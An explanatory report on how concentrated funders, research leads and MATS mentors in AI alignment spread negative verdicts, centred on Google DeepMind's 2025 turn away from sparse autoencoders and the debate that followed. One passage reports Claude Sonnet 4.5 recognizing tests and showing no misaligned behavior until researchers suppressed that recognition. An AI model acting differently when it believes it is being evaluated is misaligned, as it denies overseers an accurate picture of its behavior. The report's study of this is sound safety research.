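# How concentrated funding and mentoring spread negative verdicts in AI alignment research

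## Who funds, leads and teaches alignment research

AI alignment researchers look for ways to make advanced AI systems reliably do what people intend, without harmful behaviour. Their work ranges from experiments on current language models to mathematics about idealized agents. It is the technical core of AI safety, a wider field that also includes policy, security and the training of newcomers.

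About 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, according to a rough count that misses many academics and Chinese groups. A much smaller number decide what the rest work on. If one critique of an approach convinces them, the approach could lose most of its researchers within months. It is unclear how often this happens, and whether it helps the field learn faster or makes its mistakes harder to correct.

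### Three kinds of decider

The largest funder of alignment research is Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruiting post for its AI teams, a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. The job also includes reshaping proposals and, increasingly, starting new organizations by spotting a gap, finding a founder and providing the money. An approach that the staff think little of can therefore go unfunded without anyone rejecting an application, because no organization is founded to pursue it.

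A missing grant is just as easy to over-interpret. In the comments on the same post, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker listed more mundane reasons why good groups are short of funding. Staff may not have had time to look at them again, or the groups may be waiting for money from other donors so that they depend less on Coefficient Giving.

A research lead sets the direction of a research team, usually inside an AI company. The lead controls the time of salaried staff and some of the company's computing power, and can change the team's direction without asking an outside funder, so these decisions don't appear in grant records.

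A mentor is a senior researcher who selects and supervises newcomers in a training program and suggests or approves their projects. The roles overlap. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has worked with about 60 fellows of MATS, a large fellowship program that pairs newcomers with mentors, according to its *Summer 2026* page. When someone in that position changes their mind, the new view can reach both a company team and many newcomers at once.

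### When a loss of effort counts as amplification

A negative verdict is a public or private judgement that an approach is not worth the effort currently going into it. A Google DeepMind team published one in 2025 on sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active, hopefully interpretable, components. Deprioritization is milder and means moving people or money away from an approach without declaring it worthless. For example, the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* listed among its planned changes a smaller share of the program's portfolio for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models.

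Amplification is how much more a verdict reduces effort when few people decide than it would if many people decided independently on the same evidence. A drop in effort alone does not show amplification, because a good critique should make people leave the research it criticizes.

Suppose 100 researchers work on an approach, a critique appears, and a year later only 20 remain, a loss of 80. If many independent deciders weighing the same critique would have kept 40 researchers on the approach, amplification accounts for 20 of the 80. If they would also have kept only 20, there is no amplification, even though 80 researchers left. Amplification is negative if a few stubborn deciders keep 70 researchers on an approach when independent deciders would have kept only 40.

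Nobody can look up the 40, because the field developed only once, with the decision-makers it had. Any estimate has to be indirect, based on who moved and when, the reasons they gave, or settings where a comparison is possible.

Correct critiques can also be amplified, in which case the extra people who leave early avoid some wasted years. If the critique is wrong, amplification makes a false rejection more likely, where the field drops an approach that was worth further work.

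### How concentrated the money is

The effective number of funders accounts for how much each funder gives, whereas a plain count treats a fund that gives $3 million the same as one that gives $400 million. It equals one divided by the sum of the squares of each funder's share of the total. If four funders give equal amounts, the effective number is 4. If one of the four gives 97% of the total and the others give 1% each, it is about 1.1.

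The longest run of figures comes from a public data set of the field's history, with 323 dated events from 2005 to June 2026, each tied to a primary source. Its four largest philanthropic funders are these:

- Open Philanthropy, $304.5 million
- the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mostly distributes the money of the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, $144 million
- the Future of Life Institute, $39 million
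- the FTX Future Fund, $18.7 million before its parent company collapsed in 2022

The four funders' shares are roughly 60%, 28%, 8% and 4%. The squares of these shares add up to about 0.45, and one divided by 0.45 is about 2.2, so the money is about as concentrated as if two equal funders supplied it.

Funding is less concentrated when government money is counted. The data set includes $159 million from the UK's AI Security Institute, $74 million from the British research agency ARIA, and $106 million from six public bodies in Canada, Australia, the United States and the EU. Adding these and a $9.2 million fund backed by AI companies raises the effective number to 4.9.

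Both results lean on a choice about Open Philanthropy. The $304.5 million is the sum of its yearly totals, whereas the other figures add up separate grants and programs. The data set lists only $176.8 million of individual Open Philanthropy grants, and using that figure spreads the money out noticeably:

| Funders counted | Open Philanthropy at its yearly totals | Open Philanthropy at its listed grants |
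|---|---|---|
| Four largest philanthropies | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| The same four plus government and corporate money | 4.9 | 6.1 |

The data set also omits some grants or lists them under other headings. It shows about $1 million of grants for interpretability over its whole span, but Open Philanthropy gave the research group EleutherAI $2.6 million for interpretability in November 2023. The totals are also cumulative, which makes them a poor guide to who could fund an alignment project today. They include grants from a funder that no longer exists and $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in 2017.

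The public money is the weakest part of the count for that purpose, so an effective number near 5 is generous. Most of the British institute's $159 million is the £100 million budget announced for a government taskforce. The rest is the Alignment Project, a grant program for outside researchers. In February 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* put that program at £27 million for some 60 projects, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Counting only the Alignment Project from the British institute's money lowers the effective number from 4.9 to about 4.3. The other national institutes put much of their money into evaluations, which are tests of what models can do, and a researcher with a new idea about alignment cannot necessarily apply for any of it.

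The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest compiled in summer 2026, gives newer figures, but only for philanthropy. Many of its entries are estimates, and it counts a small amount of money twice when one fund passes money through another.

| Funder | Given in 2025, $ million | Expected in 2026, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
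| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| SFF | 35 | 30 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 |

Two smaller funds, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), each have a single yearly figure, $10 million and $3 million respectively. Including these amounts in both years gives an effective number of funders of about 1.8 for 2025 and 2.7 for 2026. Coefficient Giving's share falls from 72% to 56%.

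The 2025 figure is fairly reliable. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding that year, up from $168 million in 2024. Using $351 million instead of the bulletin's $400 million gives a figure of 2.0. The 2026 figure is less reliable because it depends heavily on the OpenAI Foundation, whose safety-related program also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. Without that foundation, the figure falls back to 2.1.

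### One purse, several judges, and the reverse

The effective number measures purses. Amplification depends on judgements, and the two can come apart in either direction.

Some funders rely on several people's judgment, so counting each as a single decision-maker understates the variety of views. SFF brings in temporary evaluators to recommend grants, and Manifund lets its regrantors decide independently.

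The table seems to understate the concentration of funding more than it overstates it. Coefficient Giving says in the recruiting post that it advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions to give. Lightcone Commons, a fund announced in 2026, starts with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and LTFF, so a new fund in the table may not represent a new donor. These ties make correlated judgement more likely, where several decision-makers reach the same verdict because they rely on the same sources, without each having tested it.

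At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The funder adopted this rule to act faster. Two of its grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization under Geoffrey Irving.

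Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, argues that a single program officer's decision can nearly determine whether an organization survives, and recalls strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. Lewars, who runs a firm that advises donors, declares this conflict of interest. Lewars also claims that Coefficient Giving outspends almost every other AI safety funder at least tenfold, which is slightly overstated for 2025, when Longview gave about a seventh as much, but fair for the rest of the table. The account of the meetings is more relevant to how negative verdicts spread, because if grantees adjust their plans to a funder's expected opinion, a negative verdict can influence them before the funder has turned anyone down.

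Coefficient Giving concedes part of this in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published a month before it changed its name from Open Philanthropy. It describes itself and its main donor as "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and says that others could correct its blind spots. In the example it gives, Open Philanthropy was slow to act on the view that better AI models had raised the returns to technical safety work, while AISTOF was already making independent grants there. AISTOF covered for Open Philanthropy in this case, though with a far smaller budget.

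New donors may make alignment funding less concentrated, though much will depend on whether they hire their own people to evaluate research or ask the existing evaluators. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported a projection by Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Anthropic has since listed, and its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares before spring 2027. Berger does not expect Coefficient Giving to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" in what follows.

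### Inside the companies

None of these figures include what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which is the money research leads direct. The number of people is also uncertain. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson (2026) estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of those safety staff were at OpenAI, whereas the rough 2025 count of 600 technical researchers had put OpenAI at 15. Growth can hardly explain a gap that wide, so the two counts must be based on very different definitions of "safety". Neither count separates the people who choose a team's direction, who are the ones that matter for amplification, from those who carry it out.

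### MATS and its gates

MATS runs in Berkeley and London. By early 2026 it had trained 446 fellows with more than 100 mentors, and by August it had 631 alumni, according to *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open*. That is a large number relative to the field, which had about 600 full-time technical researchers in 2025, although some alumni work on policy or have left the field.

Mentors make the final decision on who gets into MATS. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026. MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* describes how language models screened and scored the applications, and how each stream (a mentor or group of mentors with a shared research agenda) then ranked its own candidates. The top-ranked candidates received about 120 offers.

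*MATS mentor selection* describes a "chain of trust" in which MATS staff pick advisors, the advisors pick mentors, the mentors pick fellows, and the fellows often pick their projects. It also reports that for winter 2024-25, 87 would-be mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows, when the program expected to take 80. To guide the choice of mentors, staff wanted expert opinion on the quality of research directions from a range of perspectives. Seeking a range of perspectives works against correlated judgement, but relying on expert opinion means that an advisor's low opinion of an approach can directly affect how many newcomers will work on it.

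Fellows' freedom then varies by stream. Some mentors assign a direction and let fellows decide how to pursue it, while others offer a list and welcome counter-proposals. In the largest shared stream, researchers from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects in the first week. Whoever pitched a project becomes its primary mentor, and MATS gives that person the main say on its milestones.

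The main program lasts 10 to 12 weeks, which is too short for most projects to reach publication, so fellows finish their work in an extension phase. To enter it in 2024, they needed a mentor's endorsement and outside money, generally from LTFF or Open Philanthropy, which had itself supplied about 40% of LTFF's money in 2022. MATS alumni and contractors also assessed the research plan. Of 50 applicants, 36 were accepted, and about three quarters of those went on to publish something, even if only a blog post or a codebase. A fellow who wanted to continue with an approach that the mentor had given up on had few alternatives, but the 72% acceptance rate doesn't show whether that ever stopped anyone.

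MATS fellows no longer have to win their own grants for the extension, which now lasts 6 to 12 months and comes with a stipend of $7,680 a month and computing support. More than 80% of those who apply for the extension get it. MATS still relies on philanthropy, with Coefficient Giving among its backers, but a funder that supports the whole program has less need to judge each fellow's topic. The mentor's opinion of an approach therefore probably carries more weight than it did in 2024.

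## The 2025 verdict on sparse autoencoders

On March 26, 2025, Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it was moving away from research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Less than a year earlier, in an April 2024 progress update, the team had named its two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them. The change is unusually well documented because the team published its experiments and reasoning, then defended both in public.

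### What SAEs and probes do

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment it processes. Activations hold the information the model has computed so far, but a single number rarely corresponds to a single concept. A common explanation, called superposition, is that the model has more concepts than numbers to store them in. It therefore stores each concept as a direction, a particular mixture of many numbers, and these directions overlap. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) presented work on superposition as a foundation for the field's larger ambitions.

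An SAE is an attempt to undo the overlap. It rewrites a list of activations x as a sum of directions:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here b is a constant, each d is the direction of one component, and each z measures how active that component is. The SAE has far more components than x has numbers, but nearly all the z's are zero at any moment. One SAE that Google DeepMind released for its open model Gemma 2 9B has about 131,000 components, with around 114 active at a time. Training keeps both the error in the rebuilt activations and the number of active components small. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance, so they have to work out afterwards what a component stands for, usually from the texts on which it is most active.

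If the components matched the concepts a model uses, researchers could see what it was representing, including things they had not thought to look for. The most ambitious hope was for a complete inventory of these concepts, which would let researchers check a model for deception and know that no unexplained part of it had escaped the check.

SAEs quickly became popular after two teams published SAEs for language models in 2023. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an interpretability researcher who still thinks well of SAEs, attributes much of their popularity to Nanda's charisma and the number of excitable young people Nanda was mentoring. This is one person's impression, but if it is right, concentrated influence drew people into SAE research before it drove any away, and part of a later decline would only undo the earlier excess.

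Nobody knows the true list of concepts in a language model, so researchers could not check SAEs against it. They mostly measured how accurately SAEs rebuilt the activations for a given number of active components, but an SAE that scored better on this measure was not necessarily more useful.

A linear probe is older and much simpler than a sparse autoencoder. To build one, a researcher collects labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless prompts, records the model's activations on each, and fits weights so that the weighted sum of the activations is high for one group and low for the other. The probe detects only the distinction those labels mark. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda described probes as a boring technique that works and takes little enough compute to run every time people use a model.

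Researchers can combine the two methods by training a probe on SAE components instead of raw activations. They compare each component's average activity in the two groups of examples, keep the few components that differ most, and fit the probe's weights to those. An ordinary "dense" probe uses every activation, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. A sparse probe uses only a handful of meaningful concepts, so it should be less prone to this and work better on unfamiliar data. Researchers could test that prediction without an answer key.

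### A test on 113 datasets

The first large test appeared in February 2025 and came out of Nanda's MATS stream, with Nanda as senior author. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a newspaper had run a headline on its front page. They trained probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on a Llama model.

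An SAE loses some information when it rebuilds activations, so they expected dense probes to win when good data was plentiful. They concentrated on four harder conditions:

- few training examples, from 1,024 down to 2
- lopsided classes, where one answer is much rarer than the other
- wrong labels, on up to half of the training examples
- test data that differs from the training data, for instance because it is in another language

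For the first two conditions, the researchers imagined a practitioner choosing among five standard methods. The practitioner picks the method that does best on validation data, and the researchers record its score on separate test data. They then add SAE probes to the options and repeat the process. If SAEs are useful, the second score should be higher. In the other two conditions, the validation data would mislead the practitioner, so the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, the standard dense probe.

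SAE probes did not meaningfully improve the average score in any of the four conditions. When data was plentiful and clean, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, which slightly lowered the average score.

In one failure, the task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence, and the SAE had a component that seemed to do this. The researchers scored probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The component scored 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 after they translated the sentences into French. It had apparently picked up the English phrase rather than the concept.

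Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues tried to find out why. Their SAE probes, which used only the last token (word or word fragment) of a prompt, beat the alternatives 2.2% of the time. When the SAE probes used the whole prompt, as Anthropic's had, the figure rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the dense probes were also given a good way to use the whole prompt, so more than half of the apparent gain had come from comparing SAE probes with a weak baseline.

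Similarly, an SAE component helped identify many mislabelled sentences in a well-known grammar dataset, but logistic regression could also identify such sentences.

Kantamneni and colleagues described their work as a single data point, not a wholesale critique of SAEs. They also conceded that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might help a probe only a little, in which case probing would be a poor way to judge SAEs.

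### A test on harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind had been running their own experiment on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They chose a task with an obvious practical use, detecting harmful requests even when the user adds a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals.

They trained the probes on 4,046 examples. A monitor that detects only the jailbreaks it was trained on would be of little use, so for the main test they used 3,850 examples from a shifted distribution, with different source datasets, jailbreaks absent from the training set, and harmless prompts that looked harmful.

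The dense probes were close to perfect, with an AUC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the shifted data. A probe on a single SAE component could not fit the training data. A sparse probe on about 20 components fitted the training data and handled new examples of the same kind, but it did worse than the dense probe on the shifted data, where the team had predicted it would do better.

The SAEs might have been at a disadvantage because their training text did not include the model's own chat responses, so the team fine-tuned them on chat data. Fine-tuning closed only about half the gap between the SAEs and the dense probes.

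The size of the gap is less clear. In their summary, Smith and colleagues call the sparse probes distinctly worse on shifted data, but their detailed results describe a generally small gap once a probe uses five or more components. The dense probes also left almost no room for improvement, so an SAE probe could at best have matched them. The experiment is good evidence that SAEs were unnecessary for this task, but weaker evidence about harder tasks where dense probes struggle.

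The team also trained dense probes on activations rebuilt by the SAE and compared them with probes trained on the originals. The probes on rebuilt activations scored about 0.002 lower on familiar test data and 0.048 lower on shifted data, or 0.039 lower after chat fine-tuning. The SAE was evidently discarding information that mattered mostly for unfamiliar prompts.

SAEs proved useful for checking the data before the comparison began. One of the components that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realized that only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences, which also kept the dense probes from learning them. They acknowledged that this slightly biased the comparison against SAEs, but thought simpler methods could have found the same flaws.

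The team offered several explanations for the failure and guessed that more than one was true. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, in which case better SAEs would not help. Or these SAEs may have missed or blurred the relevant concepts, which better training could fix. The team also said they were much less sure than before that even an ideal SAE should perform best in this comparison.

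### Four statements in one post

The team's post contains four statements that readers can easily run together, though they rest on very different amounts of evidence.

- On one task and one model, sparse SAE probes generalized worse than dense probes. The team measured this.
- The team was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". It would turn to other projects, such as comparing different versions of a model and studying models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive.
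- The interpretability community was, the team speculated, somewhat over-invested in SAEs.
- SAEs were not useless, and the team did not think that everyone should stop working on them. It would keep them as a tool.

The second statement is a deprioritization, because it concerns only the team's own time. The third is a negative verdict, because it concerns how much effort everyone else should put into SAEs. It also has the least support of the four. The team did not say how many people were working on SAEs or estimate how many should be.

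Smith and colleagues called the probing results disheartening but not enough on their own to justify a change of direction. They also cited three other papers with negative results on probing, unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) and steering (changing a model's outputs by altering its activations), and listed known flaws in SAEs. The successes they knew of mostly involved niche or contrived tasks, and they reasoned that if SAEs were a big advance, it should not be so hard to find cases where they beat simple methods.

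That argument depends on the search behind it, which was only partly independent. Two of the three papers share authors with the DeepMind post. Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-wrote the probing paper (Kantamneni and colleagues), and Arthur Conmy co-wrote the one on unlearning. Their results may be sound, and the people involved had built SAEs themselves and had good reason to want them to work. But overlapping groups are likely to share a view of which tasks make a fair test, so these two papers are weaker confirmation than two from unconnected researchers would be. The steering paper, by Wu and colleagues, shares no authors with the post. The team could also cite Apollo Research, a separate organization, which had found that dense probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception.

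The team also said in the post that it could imagine returning to SAEs if it found an especially important and tractable direction, or if someone made significant progress on the core problems with SAEs. It encouraged others to diagnose known flaws in SAEs and look for ways to train them with less compute, and it named the recent Matryoshka SAE design as a hopeful sign.

Much of this seems not to have reached other researchers. Garriga-Alonso describes meeting people who said that SAEs don't work and implied that it was time to do something else, which he calls an overcorrection. He identifies the DeepMind post as the apparent turning point, but also lists earlier setbacks. Lee Sharkey's group had given up on SAEs for theoretical reasons, and Heap and colleagues had found that the usual SAE methods gave equally good-looking results on networks with random weights. Some people would therefore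 have left SAE research even without the DeepMind post. The post's date also doesn't clearly mark the start of the shift, because Nanda had already published a list of favored research directions for MATS applicants on February 6, the same month as a grant call from Open Philanthropy.

### Whether probing was a fair test

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected on X that sparse probing does not test whether SAEs break activations down well. Even if an SAE were perfect, with every component clear and nothing missing, Marks would not expect a sparse probe on it to generalize much better than a dense one. A few components may not be enough to define a concept such as harm, even when the full set is complete. Marks thought the experiments instead tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. If they don't, that is a limitation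 of interpretability in general, not of SAEs in particular.

Marks was also disappointed by the tasks researchers had been choosing for tests of interpretability, and admitted leaving most of these thoughts in private documents and Slack messages. The case for a different kind of test had therefore been much less visible than the negative results.

Nanda replied to Marks that the change of mind did not come from the harmful-intent experiment alone. Several attempts at practical tasks had failed, SAEs had shown a range of flaws, and the few successes seemed contrived or were limited to discovery. Nanda still counted the harmful-intent result against SAEs, arguing that if they were to be justified on practical grounds, they should work on tasks people care about, and that a clear gap suggested they had not found the right concepts. Members of the team disagreed about how much weight the experiment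 deserved.

Nanda also conceded that it was awkward to present an overall change of mind alongside research that was only one factor in it, though the more emotionally salient one. Readers will naturally connect the two, and might then think that a flaw in the experiment refutes the verdict or that a convincing experiment settles the matter.

Marks accepted many of Nanda's reasons but disagreed about what some of them showed. Marks counted poor reconstruction and blurry components as evidence against SAEs. But when a simple method from outside interpretability performs better, Marks argued, the task needed less interpretability than people had thought. Marks put dense probes in that category when researchers use them only as classifiers. On this reasoning, part of the evidence against SAEs was evidence against the whole field, so the objection made the negative results apply more widely instead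 of defending interpretability against them.

In a later comment, Marks granted that many people had hoped SAEs would give an exhaustive and highly accurate account of a model's computation, and that those people probably did need to revise their views substantially. Marks had only ever treated SAEs as a fancy way of clustering activations, so had less reason to be disappointed.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) had already tested the original hope more directly, by training a second SAE on the components of a first one. If the first had found basic units, the second should have had nothing to split. Instead, it split a component for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". This supports the DeepMind team's pessimism about true concepts without relying on probes, though Nanda was a co-author here too. Leask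 and colleagues thought SAEs might still be useful tools, with researchers choosing the size to suit the task.

Later probing results are still mixed. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025), SAE features generalized better than the original features, while *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that dense probes also fail on new combinations of familiar concepts.

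### From one method to a whole ambition

By July 2025 Nanda's doubts extended beyond SAEs. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda said that the ambition of fully understanding a model had not worked out, and that interpretability would never guarantee that a model was not deceiving anyone. But Nanda did not want people to scale back interpretability as a whole, and thought its prospects had gone from a low chance of being an incredibly big deal to a high chance of being a medium one.

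Nanda even picked out an SAE result as a favorite. Anthropic researchers had trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it, and a team with an SAE won easily. But Marks, who led the project, already considered that result weaker by then, because a plain semantic search of the training data had turned out to work well too.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave the wider verdict on December 1, 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team said that over the past year it had given up "ambitious reverse-engineering", the attempt to work out almost completely how a network computes its outputs. It would now pick problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, try the simplest methods first, and measure progress on proxy tasks, which are concrete tasks on today's models that stand in for what researchers will need to do with future ones. It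 also called on interpretability researchers in companies and universities to do the same.

The team used SAEs as a case study. It had spent much of 2024 on them, and felt that it had learned little in the first six months because it was improving reconstruction scores without knowing what a better score was worth. It had learned far more from proxy tasks. In December, the team said it had dropped SAE research because the method did not seem useful enough to justify the field's level of investment. In March, it had only speculated about over-investment at the end of its argument, and it still had no figures for how much effort the field was putting in.

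The main example of the new approach came from Anthropic. When researchers there tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behavior, the rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests. A group led by Jack Lindsey took a single pair of contrasting prompts, computed the difference in activations between them, and subtracted that direction while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behavior then rose to about 8%. SAEs had not done better than this simple method.

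It is a striking success for simple methods on one problem. Its only evidence about complete reverse engineering is that nobody needed it in this case. Lindsey did not fully agree with the lesson the DeepMind team drew. The team reported that Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not particularly helpful during the research, and is wary of focusing on them too much.

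The team had other reasons for pessimism about reverse engineering. SAEs and similar methods still had large errors that showed no sign of going away. Networks can also compensate when a researcher disables a part, which makes it hard to tell what that part was doing.

As in March, the verdict came with substantial hedges. Google DeepMind described ambitious reverse engineering as one bet among several and denied that it was useless or should stop. The team said it was hard to tell whether too many people were working on it, and its members disagreed about how much curiosity-driven research the field should do. In a comment on the post, Richard Ngo doubted that this kind of reasoning leads to important science at all.

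The team addressed its advice to the marginal researcher, the next person deciding what to work on. Such advice can be right for each reader but go wrong if most readers follow it, because once enough people have moved, the next person would do more good by staying. The team wanted part of the field to keep doing basic science but did not say how much. A research lead can leave that question open in an essay, but a funder has to settle it in some form when allocating a budget.

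Spoken versions of the verdict tend to be blunter. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same week, Nanda (2025) used an expletive in describing the field's pursuit of near-complete understanding as basically useless in the Sonnet case. Nanda was also more favorable to SAEs than many summaries of the verdict have been, calling them pretty great for suggesting hypotheses that nobody expected, but said that they lose to simple methods when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

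### Gao's answer

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published on December 5. Gao thought ambitious interpretability was far from dead and gave two reasons to keep pursuing it.

The first was about telling apart different explanations for the same behavior. A scheming model may behave identically to one that isn't scheming, and outside tests reveal only a little at a time. Gao compared such testing to finding a bug by printing messages from a program, and looking inside the model to opening the program in a debugger and seeing at once that several of your assumptions were wrong.

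The second was that advanced AI will probably look quite different from current models, and people who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting when it will stop working. The DeepMind team had a partial answer. It expected the first truly dangerous systems to resemble today's models fairly closely, especially if they arrive soon.

Both sides agreed that research needs feedback but disagreed about what should provide it. Google DeepMind wanted to judge ambitious work, like any other approach, by how much it helped with tasks. Gao wanted stricter tests of whether researchers understood the model. One such test replaces a model's activations with the values the researchers' explanation predicts, and checks whether the model still performs as well. Another disables everything outside the supposed mechanism and checks whether the behavior remains.

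According to Gao, every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests of this kind yet devised, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now. Gao took this to mean that there was plenty of room to measure progress, but someone on the pragmatic side could take it as a sign of how far away the goal is.

Gao's group had made some progress. In 2022, researchers had explained one simple behavior with a mechanism involving more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between words, each with 64 channels. Gao's group could now explain behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. As Gao noted, the comparison is not quite fair, because the group had trained new models to be easy to interpret, while the earlier work had explained an existing one. Gao hoped eventually to produce a fully interpretable model on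 the scale of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018, and to learn from it how to build larger ones.

Gao admitted that complete understanding might be impossible but defended pursuing it as a big bet with a big payoff. A commenter replied that it was unattainable because no person could hold all the detail in a modern network, and that a more modest goal would be hard to distinguish from the pragmatic one. The commenter liked most of the research Gao had listed and suspected that the two might not disagree much about what to do next.

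Another reader was glad that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were now pursuing complementary approaches. Gao answered that the post was a personal opinion, which the rest of OpenAI's interpretability team did not necessarily share.

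## Grant calls and mentors' project lists as channels

A grant call (a funder's published request for proposals) or a mentor's list of projects is harder for researchers to ignore than essays like these, because the people who write it also decide whom to fund or supervise. Open Philanthropy published a large call on February 6, 2025, the same day Nanda opened applications for a MATS stream. Both encouraged applicants to look beyond routine SAE research. The Google DeepMind team announced its change of direction seven weeks later.

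### Stars and daggers

In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million on technical safety research over five months, and more if enough good applications arrived. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for anything from access to commercial models to a new research organization.

The funder probably gave most of its money for such research outside the call. Its technical AI safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving*, a MATS page advertising a fellowship with that team. If spending on the call went to plan, the call accounted for roughly a quarter of that total.

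The staff sorted the research they wanted into 21 areas. They starred their eight favorites, put a dagger on three where they would set a high bar, and left the other ten unmarked. They advised anyone considering more than one area to avoid those with a dagger and ideally choose one with a star. Proposals outside the 21 areas could still win funding, but those inside had priority.

One of the areas marked with a dagger was designing new language models that are easier to understand. In a separate guide to the 21 areas, Open Philanthropy (2025) said that the topic had long attracted more interest than its tractability justified. The staff added that "we may lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals". Because of this second reason, a researcher with an excellent idea might not get funding because nobody at the funder could recognize it, so the reason isn't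 evidence against the topic itself.

The staff also said that the list as a whole leaned toward areas their evaluators already knew, was not an objective ranking of importance, and would probably change. A topic's low place on the list is therefore weak evidence about its merits, but it still lowers an applicant's chance of a grant, so a newcomer with no strong preference has good reason to choose a starred topic.

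Open Philanthropy invited applications even from people who had barely thought about these topics, and suggested that they read its motivations and then look through the list for promising directions. Applicants wrote 300 words and could expect an answer within about two weeks. Applying took so little effort that a discouraging list need not have stopped anyone with an unfashionable idea. But some people may have read the list and changed topic before writing anything, and they would not appear in the funder's records.

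### What the call asked of SAE researchers

New SAE methods came under "finding feature representations", one of the ten unmarked areas. The staff wanted to diversify this area beyond SAEs, which they described as the most widely studied approach. In the guide, Open Philanthropy called SAEs and their descendants a significant breakthrough but listed four problems that researchers had already published: the rebuilt activations contain persistent errors, the components may not stand for a single concept, SAEs fail to find the most basic concepts, and the directions they find may form complicated patterns that the method does not account for.

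The staff thought that small improvements might still solve these problems, but many researchers were already working on such improvements. The staff therefore required every proposal in this area to say which blind spot or limitation of sparse dictionary learning (the family of methods that includes SAEs) it would address. Thoughtful modifications of SAEs could qualify, but all else being equal, the staff preferred larger departures from existing methods, to avoid "an overfocus on a small fraction of the research landscape".

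This mainly deprioritizes the area, partly because of the flaws and partly because the area was crowded. Crowding would be a reason to diversify even if SAEs worked well. The remark about overfocus is closer to a negative verdict.

Applicants who wanted to repair SAEs would have had little trouble writing an eligible proposal in this area, but those who thought the method basically sound and wanted to train larger versions would have struggled.

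Elsewhere in the guide, the staff suggested training probes on SAE components to monitor models, and using SAEs to make a form of safety training more realistic. They also starred an area for applying "white-box" techniques, which use a model's internals, to practical tasks. Projects there had to compare these techniques with the strongest available alternatives, including "black-box" methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. To show why this mattered, the staff cited a study in which steering a model with SAE components reduced bias no better than careful prompting.

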